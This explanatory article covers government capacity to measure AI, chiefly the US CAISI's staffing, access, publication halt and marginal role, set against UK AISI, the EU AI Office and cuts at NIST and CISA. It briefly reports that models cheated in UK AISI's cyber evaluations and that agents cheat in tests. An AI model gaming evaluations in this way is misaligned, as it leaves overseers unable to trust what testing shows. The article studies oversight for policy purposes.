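# What happens to AI oversight when government measurement capacity shrinks

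## What is government measurement capacity, and why does AI oversight need it?

Measurement capacity is a public body's ability to produce its own trustworthy findings about whatever it oversees. For artificial intelligence, that means findings about what AI systems can do, how they behave once people use them, and what effects they have on things like jobs and road safety. The companies that build the systems know most about them, so a government that cannot measure has to take the companies' word or do without. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early case for building this capacity. Governments steer the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts, they wrote, but had nothing similar for AI and relied on convening experts now and then, which was too slow. (Jack Clark wrote as an employee of the AI company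 Anthropic, Jess Whittlestone as a Cambridge researcher.)

An official may have to judge whether a new AI model would help an untrained person attack a power grid. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial on a similar question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools and half without. Researchers call the difference in results between two such groups "uplift". On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. But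 the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

UK AISI also tests what models can do without a human attacker. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two practice networks, or "cyber ranges", one of which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in spring 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The ranges have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network.

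So the official has one study of people with older models and one of a newer model without people, and has to reason across the gap. The method itself is still unsettled. In November 2026 the US centre that tests frontier models was asking for public comment on a draft guide to uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre inside it began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has had the initials CAISSI.)

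### The five parts

Answering the grid question takes skilled staff, access to the model, tests and the computing power to run them, comparison data, and permission to report. These five parts make up measurement capacity. Strength in one usually can't compensate for the lack of another, so a large team with no access to a model will find out very little about it.

Staff matter because test scores need interpretation. Much of the job is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated trials to find the most a model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for a larger CAISI budget, describes evaluators trying one software setup after another, then reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved the problem or merely tried every possible answer, and whether it failed because the question was faulty. Cheating makes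 this reading more necessary. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

To measure what a model can do, governments need access to the right version of it at the right time. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their guardrails. Testing what an attacker could do after getting past the guardrails presumably requires a version without them. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could manage with the access an ordinary customer gets, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access. That was reasonable for auditing face recognition products in 2021, but it does not work for pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before release, because the developer has to hand the model over. In the United States developers do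 this voluntarily, as NIST's page on CAISI states. Government agencies can lack access even after a release. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is charged with defending US critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after it came out.

The amount of computing power used in a test affects its findings. Models work in tokens, small chunks of text, and testers cap how many a model may use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a human expert would need. An institute with little computing power could therefore report, in good faith, that a model is much weaker than it is.

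The tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. He says that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

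Evaluators also need something to compare a result with. The RAND trial had a control group. UK AISI uses the time that human experts take on the same tasks, but it has timed people on only a little over a third of its standard cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Just six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and those have few human timings, so the comparison data are thinnest for the hardest tasks, where worrying capabilities would first appear.

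Permission to report is the easiest part of measurement capacity to overlook, because a government body can lose it without losing any staff. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026), who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants CAISI to publish a public set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. To the usual objection that publication shows adversaries what to evade, he replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. The analogy is limited because developers can spoil a published test by training a model on it, whereas a good cipher stays secure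 when its algorithm is public. This is a reason to withhold some test questions, but a much weaker reason to withhold results.

### Measuring, ordering and punishing

Measurement capacity differs from legal authority, the power to order someone to do something, and from enforcement, the power to punish them if they don't. Colin Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* borrows a scheme from Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin that helps to separate these. In their scheme, any system of control has a standard, a way of monitoring whether the standard is being met, and a way of correcting departures from it. Scott adds that different organisations often hold these parts. In most wealthy countries, legislatures write the rules, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies does the monitoring, and courts impose the penalties. The United States is unusual in how often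 one agency does all three.

Even there, some bodies only measure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce safety rules, as Claims Journal (2026) notes in its coverage of the board's inquiry into Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does regulate car safety, had opened its own inquiry in October 2025. That December, Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

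About a month later, on 12 January, a Waymo car again passed a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB can't order Waymo to change anything, but without its account, a regulator who knew only that Waymo had updated its software would not know that a person had given the car the wrong answer, and might keep looking for the fault in the code.

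Because of the split, a government that cuts the body that measures can disable another body, even if it leaves that body's budget and legal powers untouched.

Four kinds of public body do most of the measuring that AI oversight draws on:

- Measurement institutes develop tests and standards that others use. US law describes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory", in the words of govinfo's *Establishment, functions, and activities*, and NIST does not regulate. It was testing AI long before chatbots: in 2019 it published results for more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
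- AI safety institutes test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its US counterpart makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
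- Sector regulators, such as NHTSA for cars, oversee AI where it turns up in the products and services they already police. They usually combine some measuring with the power to order changes.
- Statistical offices count jobs, prices, businesses and, increasingly, the use of AI. They oversee nobody, but without their figures a government can say little about what AI is doing to the economy.

### From observation to action

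A finding passes through four stages before it makes any difference: observation, interpretation, decision, and action. In the grid case, testers run the trial, analysts work out what an 18-point uplift means, a minister or regulator judges whether the risk is acceptable, and an agency warns grid operators or asks the developer for stronger safeguards. The testers should then test again to see whether the response worked. Repeat testing turns up incidents like the one in Austin in January.

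Losing measurement capacity directly damages the first two stages. If observation fails, no information reaches the later stages. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model and officials never learn that it existed.

Failures of interpretation are harder to notice because the data have arrived and nothing appears to be missing. For example, RAND's finding of "no statistically significant uplift" could mean that AI barely helps novices, or that 157 people spread over several skill levels were too few to detect a moderate effect. A busy official reading the summary may miss this distinction, which a statistician will see at once. Similarly, a model may fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because the testers ran out of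 tokens.

Without government findings, ministers still have to make decisions, using the developer's account or a newspaper story in place of evidence. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, without public measurement, AI deployments would catch policymakers by surprise and lead to hurried, ill-informed lawmaking. They also expected industry to fill the gap with measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests. IFP's account of spring 2026 fits the first prediction fairly well. After Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger hacking abilities, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. But IFP is arguing for funding, and such a jump in abilities might have caused some scrambling even if the government had measured them well.

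Scott traces a more basic doubt to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators can never know enough about a market to intervene in it effectively. If that is right, better measurement mostly creates false confidence. But Hayek was concerned with commands that disrupt a whole market. Whether a particular model can complete a particular simulated attack is a much smaller question, and UK AISI has shown that a public body can answer it. The doubt is stronger for AI's effects on society, where Whittlestone and Clark themselves accept that measures and datasets won't be sufficient.

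### Absolute and relative capacity

Oversight depends on relative capacity, which is a government's measurement capacity compared with the amount and difficulty of what it has to measure. Budgets and headcounts describe only absolute capacity.

Suppose an institute has 50 staff and 10 new models to test in a year, or five people per model. The next year it has 60 staff and 20 new models, or three people per model. Its absolute capacity has grown by 20%, but its capacity relative to the task has fallen by 40%. Dividing the growth factor for capacity by the growth factor for the task gives the fraction of relative capacity that remains: 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. If each model also takes 50% more work to test, the fraction is 1.2 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.4, a fall of 60%.

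The difficulty may be growing faster than that. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded the trend. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. UK AISI also finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises nearly in proportion to the time a human would take. Together, these figures imply that testing models at the limit of their abilities would use roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year as the year before, though falling prices per token would offset part of the cost.

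Tests also become less useful as models improve. By spring 2026 the two newest models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's standard cyber set, and when the testers removed the token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a limit. The institute had lost no staff or money, but it could no longer measure how capable the best models were with a test that had worked a few months earlier. In its cost estimate for CAISI, IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That looks much too optimistic, at least for cyber tests.

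Relative capacity can also rise without new staff. UK AISI has released a tool that ends a test run once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for harder cases. AI models can also take over some of the testers' work. Staff per model is therefore only a rough guide to relative capacity, and a 40% fall in that ratio doesn't necessarily mean 40% less knowledge.

When capacity shrinks, in either sense, three effects are plausible. Departing staff may take tacit knowledge with them, meaning skills that nobody has written down or that nobody could fully write down. A regulator that can no longer gather its own data may come to depend on data from the companies it oversees. Detection lag, the time between a problem's first occurrence and when a body able to act learns of it, may also lengthen.

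## What has changed at the AI safety institutes?

Whether any of these effects could have appeared yet depends on how much capacity governments have lost. In February 2025, the United States seemed about to lose most of its ability to test frontier models. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and described CAISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, as "gutted". CAISI survived, and it now has testing agreements with more developers than it had then. Its losses have mostly been in stable leadership and in its freedom to tell the public what it finds.

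The fear was reasonable at the time. NIST's plan covered probationary employees, mostly recent hires, whom an agency can dismiss with little procedure. The Commerce Department had set up the institute only in November 2023, so a large share of its staff were presumably probationary. The plan also covered 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the people running the CHIPS Act's subsidies for American chipmaking.

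In March NIST dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the number in the plan. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Dismissal counts exclude resignations, though, and the institute's head had already left in February. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, mentions further departures but gives no number. At least some of the most experienced people stayed. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identified Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, as CAISI's head of AI safety, and described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

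### A new name and a narrower brief

After the cuts, the worry was about the institute's purpose. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept "safety" in the name and left the responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted him complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also promised in that statement that CAISI would evaluate commercial AI and keep it secure by national security standards. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain within NIST.

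The centre's current mission, as NIST describes it, limits its work on dangerous capabilities to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also has to assess foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last job is awkward for a body that does measurement, because it gives CAISI some reason to prefer findings that make foreign rules look unnecessary.

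The word "demonstrable" could matter too. If testers may look only for dangers that somebody has already demonstrated, they will tend to find new ones late. CAISI seems to have read the word loosely. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat in tests, and in autumn 2026 it published practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation, a subject that has little to do with weapons.

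CAISI also kept evaluating models, although observers had expected it to move from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In December 2025 it was scaling up to carry out seventeen tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan and looking for federal employees, guest researchers and nonprofit partners, ExecutiveGov reported. It also continued its work on testing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to valid and reproducible tests of language models.

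CAISI was growing in some respects a year after the cuts that were expected to gut it. Its troubles in 2026 came from the White House and the Commerce Department and had little to do with staff numbers.

### Two directors and five developers

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a specialist in frontier models and former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer writes that the White House stepped in to remove him, and links this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In the official account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked somebody else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two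 accounts disagree about whether he ever really held the job.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May, about two weeks after Fall took over, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in updated form. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers, including most of the leading American ones.

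These agreements gave CAISI access that ordinary customers don't have. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test models before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where people from other agencies can compare a model's abilities with secret information about real attackers. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

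Access has grown more clearly than any other part of CAISI's capacity, but it depends on developers who signed voluntarily and could presumably stop cooperating. The government has also not been fully open about the agreements. Transformer reports that later in the spring the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing those with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that testing was continuing.

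### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which gave much of the testing of AI for hacking ability to other agencies. The order, as summarised in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Those agencies decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

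The order also called for a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Automated tests can fit into 30 days, but in the uplift trial that RAND ran for UK AISI, people attempted tasks over about four months. A government that relies on a 30-day window will therefore learn much more about what a model can do alone than about what it can help a person do.

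The order leaves CAISI off the list of agencies in charge of the benchmarks. Some officials complained to the Journal that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But if the NSA builds good benchmarks and lets CAISI's staff work with them, the government as a whole will be able to measure more than before. The NSA has far more expertise in hacking than NIST is ever likely to have, and it knows things about foreign attackers that no civilian evaluator could put into a test.

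It is very hard for outsiders to judge whether that has happened, because the benchmarks are secret. They can at least read and criticise NIST's methods. The order concerns cyber capabilities. Biological and chemical risks stay in CAISI's brief, where a code-breaking agency has less to offer.

### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, CAISI would continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies, but might no longer be able to share its findings.

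The administration's reason was security. Officials had become more worried that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could use a published ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal or misuse, and a report on weak safeguards to get some idea of how to bypass them. CAISI also works with models before release and with safeguards removed, so its unpublished findings are probably more sensitive than those of an ordinary research group.

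Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in his 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He accepted the security concern and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's public findings, so publication helps the country as a whole find out more about AI. He also pointed to CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

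CAISI continued to publish a lot. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. NIST's list of updates for the centre includes joint work with UK AISI, the practices for incidents, the draft guide to uplift studies, and an assessment of a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

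The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The publication record suggests that CAISI has stopped publishing assessments of American frontier models but still publishes general guidance and assessments of Chinese models. This is an inference from what has appeared, since no official seems to have announced such a policy.

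CAISI's assessments of Chinese models do provide some information about American models, because CAISI compares the two. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The report places the best American and Chinese models on a single scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 1, so it would solve about 91% of them.

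This shows how far China is behind, but not how easily someone could misuse the latest American model. Most American companies and agencies use American models. Budd's best example, the work on DeepSeek, belongs to the part that survived.

The public perhaps lost less from the halt than the headlines suggested, because little was being published before it. In 2024 the American and British institutes published results of joint pre-deployment tests, but all the full model assessments on NIST's list from between the renaming in June 2025 and the halt a year later are of DeepSeek models. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the public had seen only a handful. With the halt, not publishing went from a habit to an instruction. This mattered more for the future, because models were just becoming dangerous enough for their test results to interest people outside the field.

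The security argument is weaker when similar information is already public. UK AISI published the results of its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including the model's success on a simulated industrial attack, so an adversary could read them to learn roughly how capable the model was. Withholding CAISI's overall scores protects very little in such a case. The argument is stronger for the details of an attack, or for anything CAISI learned in a classified setting, but CAISI could leave those out of a report and publish the rest. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

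### Findings that few people used

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Government testing is supposed to inform such decisions, yet Transformer's account suggests that CAISI, which is part of the same department, played a small role. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on its technical abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former AI czar. In Transformer's view, CAISI was similarly marginal when the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

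If this is right, the failure came between interpretation and decision. CAISI had people, access and tests, and it produced findings in time. The officials who made the decision had no legal duty to consult it and apparently mostly didn't, which more staff or computing power would not have changed.

This account warrants some caution because it relies on journalists' reconstruction of private conversations. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and his team's results may have influenced the decision that way, even if the team was not present when it was made. Still, nobody involved seems to have cited CAISI's tests as the reason for the government's actions.

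### A vacancy, another name and a new boss

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in that job for less than three weeks, also became acting head of CAISI. He was still acting head on 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned.

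CAISI changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September. Agencies then began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their public material. NASA added a note about the order to its general explainer about AI, now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), and NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed. Nothing of substance seems to have changed except the vocabulary.

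A change in who oversees the centre could matter more. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a study of AI's risks he had requested from his science advisers. Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to GovExec's *White House*.

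Critics of the arrangement fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings that are inconvenient for the tech industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, and the export-control episode makes the hopeful view more plausible, since CAISI's main problem that month was that decision-makers ignored it.

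The new reporting line worries critics more because CAISI can no longer publish much about American models. A body that publishes its findings can be close to those in power without much danger, because anyone can compare its reports with what officials claim. If someone in the White House altered an unpublished assessment of an American model, only CAISI's staff, the officials who had seen the original, and perhaps the developer could notice, and none of them would find it easy to complain. So far, no source has given an example of an altered finding.

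### Money and people

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include borrowed money. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. A third of this year's money is therefore borrowed and will run out. By July, Congress had not made the centre's funding more secure, though the House Science Committee had taken up a bill to raise it to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed.

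The increase looks smaller when compared with the growth in testing needs. UK AISI's results imply that tests at the limit of models' abilities use roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. If the loan raised CAISI's spending by half within a year, from $10 million to $15 million, its spending relative to the tokens needed for such tests would still fall by 57% to 75%. The real fall is surely smaller, since tokens get cheaper and much of the budget goes on salaries.

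Britain spends much more than the United States. The Associated Press says CAISI's appropriation is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's total funding, which implies a little under $90 million. The two estimates agree fairly well once the loan is counted. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Its budget per employee is therefore up to about twice as large, and some of that money presumably pays for computing power.

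The difference may show in system cards, the public documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Transformer points out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but a developer might leave out a flaw that CAISI had reported in confidence, especially one from a classified test. By number of evaluations, CAISI compares well, with more than 40 against the roughly 30 systems UK AISI had studied in its first two years. But one system can go through several evaluations, and some evaluations are much deeper than others.

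### Britain, the European Union and Canada

UK AISI cannot give developers orders and, like CAISI, depends on voluntary access. In the European Union, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or when the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations and fine a developer that refuses. The Act's original timetable had these powers starting in August 2026.

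Even with the legal right to examine a model, the AI Office could well have too few people who know how to test it well. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many more than CAISI, but they also draft guidance, fund research and encourage companies to adopt AI. Only one of its units specialises in AI safety.

Smaller institutes have to be more selective. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. That is about C$10 million a year, which in US dollars is less than CAISI's appropriation. An institute of that size can do useful research and take part in joint tests, but it can't examine every major release in depth.

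| Body | Money and staff | Access to models | Reports on frontier models | Direction since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it borrowed | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Halted for American models, continuing for Chinese ones | Access, tests and comparison data grew; technical staff roughly held; permission to report shrank |
| UK AISI | Almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff | Voluntary | Continuing | Tests and comparison data grew; staff, access and permission to report held |
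| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, most of them not testers | Power in law to demand access | Confidentiality rules protect companies' information | Legal access grew; testing strength is unproven |

The entry for CAISI's staff is the least certain, because the 2026 departures could have included a few people who are hard to replace, and a headcount would hardly show that.

UK AISI is also close to political leaders and spies, which is relevant to the worry about the White House. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. For a time it had no permanent director either. It has nevertheless kept publishing results about the most capable American models, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has not been allowed to.

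## Which other agencies that oversee AI have lost staff?

CAISI, a small part of NIST, came through 2025 in better shape than much of the agency, which had lost more than 700 jobs by early 2026. Three other agencies that deal with AI in power grids, cars and hospitals also lost people, and two of them lost between a quarter and a third of their staff. CAISI can't do their work for them, because a test of how well a language model can hack doesn't show whether a driverless car will stop for a school bus.

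### NIST's laboratories

Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, gave the figure of 700 to an advisory board, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). NIST dismissed only 73 people in March 2025, so most of the 700 must have left in other ways, such as resigning or accepting an offer to leave early. Stine's laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. It develops tests and standards for information technology and does much of NIST's AI work outside CAISI.

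The laboratory also validates encryption, confirming that the security products the US and Canadian governments buy meet the official standard. The effect of losing staff is easiest to examine here because there are figures for output as well as headcount. Reviewers read hundreds of pages for each product, and the 30 most recent validations had taken 348 days on average. But the backlog had shrunk from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be shorter if those people had stayed. He is probably right, but there is no way to measure how much shorter it would have been. The 89 people lost came from the whole laboratory, so the encryption reviewers lost fewer people than the headlines implied.

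Matthew Scholl, the chief of NIST's Computer Security Division, left in April 2025 after two decades at the agency. Two of his group leaders left in the same round of departures, including Tim Hall, who ran security testing and validation. In all, the division lost more than 20% of the 95 federal employees it had in February, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who now helps run an AI company, predicted that NIST would produce much less research for industry to use. Many firms design software around NIST documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. If those documents were abandoned, he said, companies would have to spend more on their own testing. The division's cryptography team, however, had lost only one person, and somebody familiar with the team called it "very solid".

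There is little sign so far that NIST's AI work has shrunk as Reese feared. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). It uses exclusive data, so developers presumably can't spoil the tests. Stine had told the advisory board that emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would be "top of the list" for resources. If NIST kept to that, the losses fell mainly on subjects the administration cares about less, and they are unlikely to show up in AI testing.

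NIST also kept most of its money. President Trump's spending plan for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting its $1.2 billion budget by $325 million, or 27%. Congress's package would instead cut $13 million from NIST's laboratories, which Stine called "relatively good numbers". But staff had already left by then, so NIST's appropriations don't reflect most of its lost capacity.

### The cybersecurity agency

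The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI) helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services defend their networks. AI oversight needs CISA because a test on a practice network can't show whether attackers are using AI against real ones. To learn that, the government needs both information from the operators and people who can interpret it. CISA also shares responsibility for the classified cyber benchmarks.

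Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, have left CISA since Trump took office, Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). They include David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's programme for warning organisations about ransomware. The Brennan Center's critical analysis, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. It also notes that the June order doesn't explain how CISA will find the staff to test advanced models.

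The cuts at CISA have reduced its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* CISA may also be losing information, since operators who get less help have less reason to tell it what they are seeing. But the reduced help doesn't establish that CISA now knows less about AI-assisted attacks. In August 2026, Bennie Thompson and other House Democrats wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to ask for a study of the cuts. They criticized the cuts in their letter but acknowledged that little is known about the effects.

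In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI security project to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA exists to work with infrastructure operators, yet Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) describes the agency as "nowhere to be seen". Four weeks later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the force. Experts who spoke to Geller for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) thought the group could stumble in its work with operators as a result. The force was only a month old when they made this prediction, and CISA's staff may be helping it in ways that aren't public.

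CISA is hiring again, and earlier in 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to recruit 300 people. By September, roughly 250 candidates were awaiting clearance, and the agency was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Hiring all 300 would replace about three in ten of the people who left.

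CISA's workload may grow faster than its staff. In September the agency was finalising a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The regulation should bring in more information about attacks, which staff will have to read. CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November.

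### Automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Its investigators can also request information from manufacturers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was studying tests that mix physical and virtual obstacles, as well as independent trip recorders, which would strengthen its assessments of how automated cars behave on real roads.

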